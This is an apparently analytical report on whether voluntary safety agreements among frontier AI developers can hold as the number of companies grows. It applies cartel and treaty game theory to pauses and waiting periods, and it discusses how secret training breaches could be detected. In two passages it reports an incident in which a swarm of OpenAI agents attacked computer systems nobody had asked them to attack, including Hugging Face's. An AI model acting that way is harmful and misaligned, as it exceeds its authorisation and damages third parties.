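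It is unclear how much this hurts the company. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", saying that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is less of a burden because Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security research during that time. Häggström calculated that even if six more generations of models came before a loss of control, the waits would total only 84 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. Investors may have thought the delays too small to matter, or valued the company's caution.

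For now, the most concrete restraint on the pace of frontier development is one that a single company, Anthropic, has imposed on itself. These steps are only experiments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise. They could also become stricter, as Amodei said that the waiting period might grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

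### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, bringing the membership to six. The Forum publishes guidance on topics such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, and its members helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities.

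This kind of sharing requires little of the members, but outsiders can't easily judge compliance because the companies share the information in confidence. A member that withheld an embarrassing flaw would face no stated penalty, and the others might never learn of it.

The Forum's six members and the accord's six signatories make up eight companies in total, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in both groups. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord, while xAI and Nvidia signed it but were not among the Forum's six. A developer can evidently take part in some arrangements while staying out of others.

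李 describes SAFA as an attempt to create something with more power to act than the Forum. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical of the whole approach and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

### Sixteen companies, later twenty

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Four more signed later. The signatories included all the leading American developers of the time and companies from other countries, including Zhipu (China), Mistral (France), Samsung (South Korea) and G42 (United Arab Emirates).

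Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. No smaller group of developers has publicly made a more demanding promise.

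But each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had crossed them. A company could technically keep its promise by setting thresholds it never expected to reach. The signatories also did not appoint an inspector or agree on what would happen to a company that broke its promise.

Outside groups have tried to track compliance. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025, so eight of the twenty signatories had apparently not published one, the easiest part of what they agreed to do. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would finish within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI missed that deadline, though xAI published a full version later in 2025.

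Published frameworks can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the twelve documents against practices from other safety-critical industries and scored them between 8% and 35%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the companies never promised to manage risk as the nuclear or aviation industry does.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went unresolved because nobody had the job of deciding whether the company had complied with the Seoul commitments. Google released the model in March 2025 and published safety information about it some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments, which include promises of transparency. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments did not specify how soon after a release a company must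 publish safety information, so both sides could hold to their positions.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers state in their policies that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. Rivals can see from these clauses how a company intends to respond, much as they could from a trigger strategy, but the clauses are not agreements.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models, allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, establish that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had added a similar provision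 to its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024, reasoning that if someone else were already exposing the world to a danger, Anthropic would add little to it.

Clauses like these are a mild form of punishment, since a developer that drops its safeguards loses some of the protection it got from others' restraint. They are meant for emergencies, but because one company's conduct can trigger them, they are more likely to be triggered as the number of developers grows. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance per year of releasing a risky system without proper safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 19% with two rivals, 41% with five and 86% with nineteen.

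Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version in February 2026. Under the earlier versions, the company would stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version no longer promised this unconditionally, and it separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would now consider delaying development if it was leading the race and judged the risk of a catastrophe to be significant. It also committed to matching or exceeding its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

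The 2026 revision therefore ties Anthropic's commitments to its rivals' conduct in two ways. Matching the best safety effort in the industry can raise standards, and a larger group is more likely to include a developer whose effort is worth matching. Delaying only when ahead resembles the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh studied, in which the leader waits while the laggard catches up. That works well with two developers if one is clearly ahead. But if six are within a few weeks of one another, each can argue that it has no lead to give up, and the clause may never apply.

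OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the most generous conditional promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival met the description, so rivals can rely very little on the promise.

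### Have larger groups signed weaker terms?

The table lists each arrangement by the number of companies involved.

| Companies | Arrangement | What they promised | Outside check | Known compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic's steps, November 2026 | Delays in training, using and releasing its own models | Embedded evaluators | Just begun |
| 2 | Mutual tests, 2025 | One round of tests on released models | Published results | Complete |
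| 3 | SAFA, planned | Common rules for tests, incident reports and audits | Qualified auditors | Not yet launched |
| 4, later 6 | Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | Sharing of threat information and good practice | None in public | Unknown |
| 6 | White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | An auditor for each company | Too early to judge |
| 16, later 20 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | No model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds | Published frameworks | 12 of 20 published one |

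Larger groups have not signed weaker written terms. The largest group promised not to build dangerous models, while the smallest only tested models that customers were already using. A clearer difference is that companies in larger groups kept more freedom to define their own obligations. Twenty companies could agree to have thresholds because each chose its own. This avoided the kind of disputes over terms that ended many cartels, but it also made a breach difficult to prove.

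Compliance looks worse in the largest group, though this may be because of which companies joined rather than how many. Twelve companies in that group published a framework, including all six signatories of the White House accord. Most of the eight that did not were some way behind the frontier. The voluntary commitments that the Biden White House arranged in 2023 offer a slightly better comparison, because seven companies signed first and nine more signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was only a little above half the maximum, and the first seven generally did better than the later nine. The first seven included most of the companies with the largest safety teams, so the difference in scores may also reflect which companies joined rather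 than the size of the group.

Three other things changed along with the number of companies, the first being the date. In 2024, a promise to stop at some future threshold probably seemed easy to make, because few developers expected to reach it soon. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI could be capable of enormous damage within 6 to 12 months, so a promise to stop might have taken effect almost immediately.

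Governments were also behind the Seoul commitments and the accord, the two largest arrangements in the table that companies signed at a single event. A government that wants a successful summit has reason to invite many companies and choose wording they can all accept. Trump opposed new rules for AI, which could explain the accord's light terms regardless of how many companies signed it.

The last is how much the promise requires of companies, which may have determined the number of signatories rather than the other way round. Companies readily join an agreement that requires little of them. If such agreements attract more signatories, large groups will tend to have less demanding promises even if group size has no effect on what a given set of companies would accept.

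The history of SAFA comes closest to a controlled comparison of group sizes, because the same government and many of the same companies were considering similar rules within a few months. A plan that needed Meta and Nvidia to go along with it stalled. Three companies that already wanted common standards then discussed tests, incident reports and qualifications for auditors, while the six that signed the accord left the standards to later meetings. Having two fewer objectors made a more specific plan possible, but the three companies have not yet launched their standards body, and they chose one another partly because they agreed.

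## Can a few developers hold to an agreement while others stay outside or enter later?

Six companies signed the White House accord, but Amazon and the Chinese developers did not. A competitor that has not joined an agreement breaks no promise by continuing as before. It benefits from any safety the members' restraint produces, and it may also win some of their customers. An agreement can therefore fail even if every member keeps it, either because too few companies join or because outsiders catch up.

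### When staying out pays

Economists call an agreement internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. A coalition is stable if it meets both conditions. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont et al., 1983) applies these tests to a cartel that sets an industry's price while the remaining firms sell as much as they like at that price. Members hold back output to keep the price up. Outsiders get the same price without holding back, so in this model they always earn more than members.

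Some members may still stay, because a departure also lowers the price. When there are few firms, the lower price can cost the departing firm more than it gains from extra sales. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that if the number of identical firms is finite, some cartel is always stable. The proof starts with one firm and adds others for as long as the next outsider would gain by joining. When this stops, no member would gain by leaving either.

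But a stable cartel may achieve very little. In their numerical example, demand grows in step with the number of firms, and in any industry with at least four firms, only a cartel of three is stable. With four firms, their formulas imply that the cartel raises each member's profit by 16% and the outsider's by 35%. The price rises about halfway from the competitive level to the level all four would choose together. With ten firms, a cartel of three raises it only 7% of the way.

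In *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition*, Selten (1973) looked for the number of firms at which staying out of a cartel becomes the better choice. Each firm first decides whether to join cartel talks, without knowing what the others will decide. Those that join can then agree on binding limits to their output. In the table, 100 is the most that all the firms could earn together.

| Firms | Each firm's profit if all join | Profit of a firm that alone stays out | Each firm's profit without a cartel | Chance that a cartel forms |
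|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 100% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 22% |
| 6 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 8.2 | 1% |

With three firms, a cartel needs all of them. If one stays out, the other two gain nothing by restricting output on their own, so the outsider earns 25 instead of the 33 it would earn by joining. With five firms, if one stays out, the other four would still form a cartel, and the outsider would earn 25 instead of 20.

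If four of the five firms formed a cartel, each member would earn 12.5, slightly more than without one. But every firm would prefer to be the one left out, and nothing determines which firm that should be. Selten's solution treats identical firms alike, so each joins the talks with 53% probability, and four or more join only 22% of the time. The paper's subtitle is "where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many", though Selten expected the dividing line to shift with costs and demand.

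Selten assumed perfect enforcement, so this obstacle is separate from the temptation to cheat and would remain even if embedded evaluators caught every breach. AI developers have one advantage over Selten's firms because they can announce their decisions and see who has joined. Even so, if one company convincingly refuses first, the others may have to choose between restraining themselves without it and not restraining themselves at all.

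### Small coalitions where the most is at stake

Treaties between countries have the same problem, because no court can force a country to join one or to stay in it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. *The economics of international agreements*, Barrett's report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), works through a case with ten countries, using formulas that can also describe six AI developers.

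Suppose that each unit of restraint by any developer raises the payoff of each of the six by 1, and that exercising *q* units lowers a developer's own payoff by *q*²/2. A developer acting alone chooses one unit, because any more would lower its payoff. Members of an agreement maximize their combined payoff, so two members choose 2 units each, three choose 3 each, and so on.

| Members | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff | Total for all six |
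|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.5 | 33 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 42 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 57 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 75 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 93 |
| 6 | 18.0 | – | 108 |

All six would do best if everyone joined, but any one of them could then leave and get 25.5 instead of 18. The other five would respond by cutting their restraint from 6 units each to 5. The departing developer loses 10 in safety from these cuts and its own, but gains 17.5 by restraining itself less. Members keep leaving until three remain. Then a member gets 7.5 whether it stays or leaves, and Barrett assumes that an indifferent party joins.

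In this example, a stable coalition has three members however many developers there are, so the benefit of an agreement depends heavily on how many stay outside. The coalition achieves all of the possible gain from cooperation when there are only three developers, 32% when there are six, 12% when there are ten and 5% when there are sixteen.

In a repeated version of this game, as in Delbono and Lambertini's arms race, the threat of permanent retaliation could keep any number of countries cooperating if their discount factor was at least 0.5. Barrett objected that after a breach, all the countries would gain by forgiving it and starting again, so a country tempted to cheat would not believe the threat. He then allowed only punishments that the others would be willing to carry out. In a version about paying for conservation, described in the same FAO report, three countries could sustain full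 cooperation when it was worth 1,823 to the group, and as many as 23 could when it was worth only 1.7.

This pattern arises because each member of a large group contributes only a small part of the total. If one leaves, the others lose little, so they have reason to cut their own contributions only a little in response. Such a small punishment is enough to keep countries in a treaty only if the treaty requires little of them.

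Barrett therefore did not take a long list of signatories as a sign of success. Nearly every country signed the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which could mean that they were cooperating fully or that the convention required only what they would have done anyway. The same doubt applies to the Seoul commitments, under which twenty AI companies each chose their own thresholds.

These results depend on the formulas chosen. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, pointed out that the consensus that stable coalitions are small came from particular examples. Of the four formulas in Barrett's report, one allows no stable agreement, while another allows anywhere from no signatories to full participation. The fact that exactly three companies are planning a standards body does not support the theory.

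Barrett's example leaves out two features of the AI industry that have opposite effects. Developers outside a pause can take members' customers, which makes staying out more attractive. But developers also differ in how much they fear a disaster, and Barrett noted that differences between countries make it easier to see how an agreement could start, because those that gain the most from it will join first.

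### Entry and catching up

Both d'Aspremont and Barrett fix the number of parties in advance. But restraint can attract new parties, and newcomers were the most common cause of collapse in the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow examined closely. In the four-firm example above, the cartel raises an outsider's profit by 35%, so a company that otherwise couldn't cover the cost of entering the industry might now do so.

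For a pause, catching up to the frontier matters more than entering the market, because a new AI company could enter long before it reached the frontier. A developer six months behind normally has to progress faster than the leaders to catch up, but if they slow down, it can catch up at its usual speed. Investors would then have more reason to fund the attempt, especially if customers were waiting for better models that the leaders had agreed not to build.

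The three companies planning the standards body are, for now, also the leaders. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first in October on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. Google's latest model was closer to the top than any of its models had been since February.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

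Other measures mostly give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI found an average of four months on general capability between January and May 2026.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October on the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.
- The UK government's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
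- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private.

The last comparison suggests that public scores may overstate the followers' abilities, possibly because developers prepare their models for tests they know. In May, Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A reasonable estimate is therefore that the best followers trail by about three to ten months, depending on the ability. Leaders may also have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka cautioned, in which case their true lead is longer.

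### How long would the lead last?

Suppose outsiders trail members by *m* months and keep moving at the normal pace, while members slow to a fraction *s* of that pace. Each month, outsiders gain 1 − *s* months of progress on the members, so they catch up after *m*/(1 − *s*) months.

| Members' pace | 3-month gap | 6-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
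| Half | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Three quarters | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Nine tenths | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |

A gentle slowdown delays the frontier no more than a full stop does, even though it appears to last much longer. Members who go at half pace for six months end up three months behind where they would have been, just as if they had stopped for three months. If the outsiders' pace does not depend on the members', members can postpone the frontier by at most *m* months, whatever speed they choose.

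This is a serious problem for pacing by American companies alone. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research. By this arithmetic, a three-month lead gives the leaders three extra months. To gain a year, they would need a longer lead than most measures now show, or the followers would have to slow down too. The global coordination that Amodei lists as his third step is meant to achieve the latter.

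The same calculation applies to waiting periods. If Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed each later model by the full 14 days, nearly seven such waits would use up a 93-day lead. On the same assumption, a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most or all of that lead within one or two models.

### Do followers set their own pace?

Outsiders would probably not carry on at full speed if the leaders slowed down, because followers can study the models that leaders release, train on their outputs, and avoid approaches that have already failed. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observes that the best closed models keep making new tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

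Suppose half of an outsider's progress came from the leaders and slowed when they did. If the leaders went at half pace, the outsider would slow to three quarters of its normal pace. It would then take a year to close a three-month gap instead of six months, and the slowdown would postpone the frontier by six months instead of three. An outsider that depended entirely on the leaders would never pass them.

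This help might come too late to preserve the lead. A developer three months behind can learn from three months of the leaders' released work, so it might keep moving at nearly full speed until it caught up, and only then slow down. The members would then have lost their market position, but the frontier would still be moving more slowly. Leaders could give followers less to copy by withholding their newest models, although a company that kept training in secret would not be pacing at all.

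A shortage of chips could also hold some followers back. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. However, the shortage has not kept the Chinese developer Moonshot far behind. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* described the company's July model as a true frontier model, built with far fewer resources than Anthropic and OpenAI have. A chip shortage in China also does not restrain an American outsider such as Amazon.

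### What a smaller lead would mean for safety

Felstead reports that Anthropic, in its essay on a joint pause, warned that slowing down could make the world more dangerous if it let the most reckless developers catch up. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change which company leads, and that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions.

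How much this warning matters depends on where the danger comes from. If followers progress independently, a slowdown by the leaders delays only the leaders, which shortens the time between leaders and followers reaching a given capability. If the main threat is that criminals will misuse a follower's model, that time is valuable because careful developers can use it to prepare defences. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. A pause by the leaders would not prevent attacks by a model that is already available, and it could delay the tools for stopping attacks by the next one.

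If the main threat is developers losing control of the most advanced systems, the leaders matter most because they reach each new level of capability first. Amodei's essay cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agreement among three leaders could postpone more dangerous incidents of this kind even if it covered nobody else. The three developers could also share the safety methods they developed in the meantime, so that followers would have better methods when they reached the same level.

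Leading developers could limit their risk by agreeing in advance to resume full speed once their lead over outsiders shrank to a set limit. With a three-month lead and a one-month limit, they could work at half speed for four months and delay the frontier by two. Alternatively, the agreement could take effect only once enough developers had joined, as some treaties do. To keep the agreement going longer, members would probably have to admit outsiders who reached the frontier, and an agreement that began with three developers might then need the consent of five or six.

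## Does adding rivals make a secret breach harder to infer?

The simplest formulas for repeated competition assume that everyone discovers a breach after one period. AI developers could not count on that, because a company can train a model in secret for months. Its rivals would have to infer the breach from signs such as a surprisingly good model, which may have an innocent explanation. Economists call this imperfect monitoring.

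### Telling a cheat from bad luck

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) explains the problem with a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20 may just be unlucky, since 20 or more losses happen by chance about 8% of the time. A player who loses 400 rounds in 1,000, when 300 losses were expected, can be almost certain that the die is unfair. AI developers have few observations to judge from, because each releases a major model only every few months.

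In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964), cartel members similarly cannot see what prices their rivals charge, but they notice when customers leave. Some customers always switch suppliers for minor reasons, so a firm that loses a few cannot tell whether a rival has secretly undercut it. Stigler assumed that a firm would suspect a rival only if it lost unusually many customers and that rival gained an unusually large share of them. He set the thresholds so that both would happen by chance about 10% of the time.

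A secret price-cutter can therefore take a few customers from each rival without arousing suspicion. The table applies Stigler's formulas to a market with 100 regular customers, 90% of whom would normally stay with their supplier, and ten new customers. The gains are percentages of the price-cutter's usual sales.

| Sellers | Undetected gain from each rival | From all rivals together | Undetected gain from new customers |
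|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 12% | 8% |
| 6 | 5.5% | 28% | 13% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 49% | 17% |

Once there are three sellers, adding more hardly changes how much a cheat gains from each rival, but the total gain rises because the cheat has more rivals to take customers from. Part of this rise occurs because the same 100 customers are spread over more sellers, which makes each seller's losses harder to interpret. If every seller had 20 customers, the total gain would rise more slowly, from 7% with two sellers to 22% with five and 32% with ten.

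In Stigler's data, the number of rivals had only a weak effect on prices. After he adjusted for circulation, newspaper advertising rates were about 5% above average in cities with one evening paper and 5% below average in cities with two. Among 345 radio stations, a 10% increase in the number of stations in a county was associated with advertising rates only about 0.7% lower. This fits his theory, in which the number of rivals matters no more than the number of buyers, how many of them are new, and how much the firms differ in size.

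### Fighting when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, turned Stigler's idea into a repeated game with a different signal. As Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out, Stigler's firms hide their prices but can see one another's sales, while Green and Porter's firms hide their output and all see the same market price. That price falls when a firm secretly overproduces, but it also falls when demand is weak, and the firms cannot observe demand directly. They deal with this as follows:

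1. They agree to restrict output and choose a trigger price.
2. Each firm keeps to its restricted output as long as the market price stays above the trigger.
3. If the price falls below the trigger, they all compete as usual for a fixed number of periods.
4. They then restrict output again until the next time the price falls too low.

A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. If the price that triggers a war is suitably chosen and the war lasts long enough, the added risk offsets the gain, so no firm cheats. Weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms know that nobody has cheated, but they carry out the price war anyway, because each would have reason to overproduce if they ignored low prices.

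In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. Even if every firm kept to the agreement, a war would start about once a year, and the firms would spend a fifth of their time in one. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s. Firms can make wars rarer or shorter by restricting output less in normal times, so noisy information also makes agreements less ambitious. AI developers that followed such a scheme would sometimes race even though none of them had broken the agreement.

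A shared signal also becomes less informative about each firm as the group grows. Suppose firms of equal size keep to an agreement until one secretly raises its output by half. Total output rises by 25% if there are two firms, but by only 8% if there are six. Suppose also that random swings in demand typically distort the firms' estimate of total output by 10%, and that the firms set the trigger to go off 5% of the time when every firm complies. The cheating firm would then set it off 80% of the time in a group of two, 51% in a group of three, 21% in a group of six and 9% in a group of sixteen.

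### How long can a breach stay hidden?

Even a sign that clearly identifies the cheat may come too late. Suppose that, in the earlier model of price competition, a cheat among *n* equal firms could take the whole profit for *L* periods before a price war began. With a discount factor of *δ*, those periods account for 1 − *δ*ᴸ of the present value of all profits. A firm that keeps the agreement gets 1/*n* of that value, so keeping it is at least as profitable as cheating when *δ*ᴸ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. Ivaldi and colleagues give the version for two firms.

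With a discount factor of 0.88 per quarter, as in the earlier illustration for AI developers, up to eight parties could keep an agreement if the lag is one quarter, and up to three if it is three quarters. With a lag of six quarters, even two parties could not. The table gives the longest delay each group size could tolerate, including the time the others take to respond.

| Developers | Longest delay between breach and response |
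|---|---|
| 2 | 17 months |
| 3 | 10 months |
| 4 | 7 months |
| 6 | 4 months |
| 16 | 1.5 months |

If a secret training run stayed hidden for eight months, until the company released the model, three developers could still sustain an agreement against such runs, but four could not. Faster detection can therefore make up for a larger group. Six developers that discover breaches within four months are about as able to sustain an agreement as three that take ten months.

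The time available to detect a breach may also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because both countries keep adding computing power that a cheat could use immediately. The leader would have to discover the breach and restart within that time.

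With the payoffs that Gan assumed, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to deter a country from cheating, because a country that is caught loses a good agreement and ends up in a race. But at that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Developers who feared that a rival might misjudge its own interests would want a better chance of catching it.

### False alarms add up

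Parties can monitor each member separately instead of relying on a shared signal, but then each member is another possible source of false alarms. Suppose an honest party has a 5% chance of looking guilty in any quarter, independently of the others. The middle column below gives the chance that at least one honest party looks guilty.

| Parties | Chance of at least one false alarm per quarter | Chance of catching a breach if the group holds false alarms at 14% |
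|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 64% |
| 6 | 26% | 52% |
| 16 | 56% | 37% |

With three parties, a quarter with a false alarm would occur about every 21 months, with six about every 11 months, and with sixteen about every five months. If each false alarm ended the agreement for good, the effect would be the same as raising the chance that the contest itself ends. At a discount factor of 0.88 and a lag of one quarter, the limit under the price formula would fall from eight parties to three.

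A larger group could demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 14%, six parties would have to lower each member's rate from 5% to about 2.5%, and sixteen would need about 1%. More real breaches would then go undetected, as the last column shows for a breach that shifts the evidence by twice its normal random variation.

Frequent testing has a similar effect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a method for detecting training from a site's power use, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% over a day of observation. If inspectors ran such a test daily for 90 days and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 9% for one site, 24% for three and 42% for six. Real results would probably not be independent, because Kimpson and colleagues note that other workloads with a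 similar rhythm can also trigger the method, and a site might run one every day. False alarms would then cluster, so a group would have fewer quarters with a false alarm than these figures imply.

### Are AI developers easier to tell apart?

Green and Porter assumed that firms cannot single out a suspect for punishment, which is only partly true of AI. Firms cannot tell from a low market price who overproduced, but a new AI model carries its developer's name, and observers can usually trace a large computing site to the company that uses it. Ivaldi and colleagues note that a cheat is easier to identify from figures for individual firms than from industry totals.

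*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows why this difference matters in large groups. In its model, cooperation depends on the amount of information per party. If everyone watches one aggregate signal, adding parties reduces the information per party, so they must be more patient to keep cooperating. If each party has its own signal, the information per party stays roughly constant as the group grows.

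Even good information helps little if the only possible punishment falls on everyone. The patience required to sustain cooperation then grows almost exponentially with the number of parties, because one party's conduct rarely decides whether the group is punished. Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast price wars with a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec, which monitors its members' sales and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules. Racing in response to a breach is closer to a price war, since it also hurts developers who kept the agreement. However, these results describe what happens as groups become very large, so they do not show how much harder cooperation is for six developers than for three.

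Progress inside an AI company is also much harder to interpret than a model release. A surprisingly good model may come from a forbidden training run, but also from better data or a more efficient algorithm. Rivals would know which company to suspect but not whether it had done anything wrong. For example, they cannot tell from outside whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research.

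Collusion is less feasible when firms have no clear joint policy to agree on, and Stigler gave "directions of research" as an example. Ivaldi and colleagues considered collusion on research very unlikely, because projects are uncertain, take a long time and are hard to monitor. But they were writing about tacit collusion, and developers with an open agreement could admit inspectors. A seventh developer would give inspectors one more company to judge, but it would not make the other six harder to interpret.

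### More watchers and more informants

Larger groups also have more members looking for breaches. Suppose a breach has the same chance of discovery every quarter until someone finds it. Under the price formula with a discount factor of 0.88, the quarterly chance of discovery needed to deter cheating rises in proportion to the number of rivals, from 27% with three developers to 67% with six. If rivals watched independently, each would need a 14% chance per quarter of noticing the breach in a group of three and 20% in a group of six. The extra watchers would therefore make up for most of the extra temptation to cheat.

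Real watchers would be less independent than this. Rivals mostly see the same released models and test scores, so five of them may notice little more than two would. Each may also leave the work to the others, as Olson's theory of collective goods predicts. If they all ran their own tests, they would produce more false alarms. Six developers that each tested the other five would run 30 tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%.

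Rivals can detect cheating more easily by combining their evidence than by making separate accusations. In Stigler's market with ten sellers and 100 customers, a cheat can raise its sales by about 50% undetected if each rival relies on its own records, but by only about 29% if the nine rivals pool them. Stigler cautioned that pooling becomes expensive as more firms take part, and that one of the firms supplying information may itself be cheating.

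A safety agreement with more members does not necessarily have more potential informants. Authorities discover some cartels because a member comes forward or an employee comes across evidence by chance, according to *Detecting Cartels*. Every company in a secret cartel has people who know about it, so a larger cartel has more potential informants. But when a developer secretly breaks an open safety agreement, the people who know are mostly its own staff, however many other companies have joined.

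The number of people who share the secret may matter more than the number of rivals. Stigler calculated that if a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about a price cut to one customer, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of 100 such cuts. The same arithmetic would apply to 100 engineers working on a forbidden training run, if each independently had a 1% chance of revealing it. Additional developers could raise that chance a little by giving the engineers more places to work next.

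## By what means could a developer's secret breach be found out?

The evidence a breach leaves depends on which promise was broken. A company that secretly exceeds a limit on the size of training runs has to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, which affects its electricity use and computing records. Skipping a promised safety test may leave no evidence except a missing document. The table covers four promises that AI developers might make to one another.

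| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train a model above a set size | Heavy use of many chips for weeks | Inspectors with computing records or detailed power readings |
| To test each model before release | A missing or inadequate test report | Anyone, if the report is missing; evaluators, if the tests were poor |
| To limit the use of AI in AI research | Logs of what AI systems did inside the company | Evaluators and staff |
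| To slow the rate of progress | Internal test scores that rise too fast | Evaluators and staff; outsiders only after a release |

A developer either exceeded a size limit or did not, but slower progress is a matter of degree. A breach of a promise to slow down may therefore be hard to prove, even with full access to the company.

### Watching from outside

Anyone can test a new model from the day it is released, but that may be long after a breach occurred. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face at this earlier stage, so tests of a final version could not have caught the attack.

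Some claims about pacing cannot be checked against public evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve safety. Nobody could confirm either report from the models the companies released.

Chip purchases and data centres indicate a company's computing capacity, but not how the company uses it. Satellite images can reveal new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines months before a site opens, but a site that trains models looks much like one that answers customers' questions. The method that Kimpson and colleagues simulated could help tell the two apart after a day's observation, but it needs detailed readings of the site's power use.

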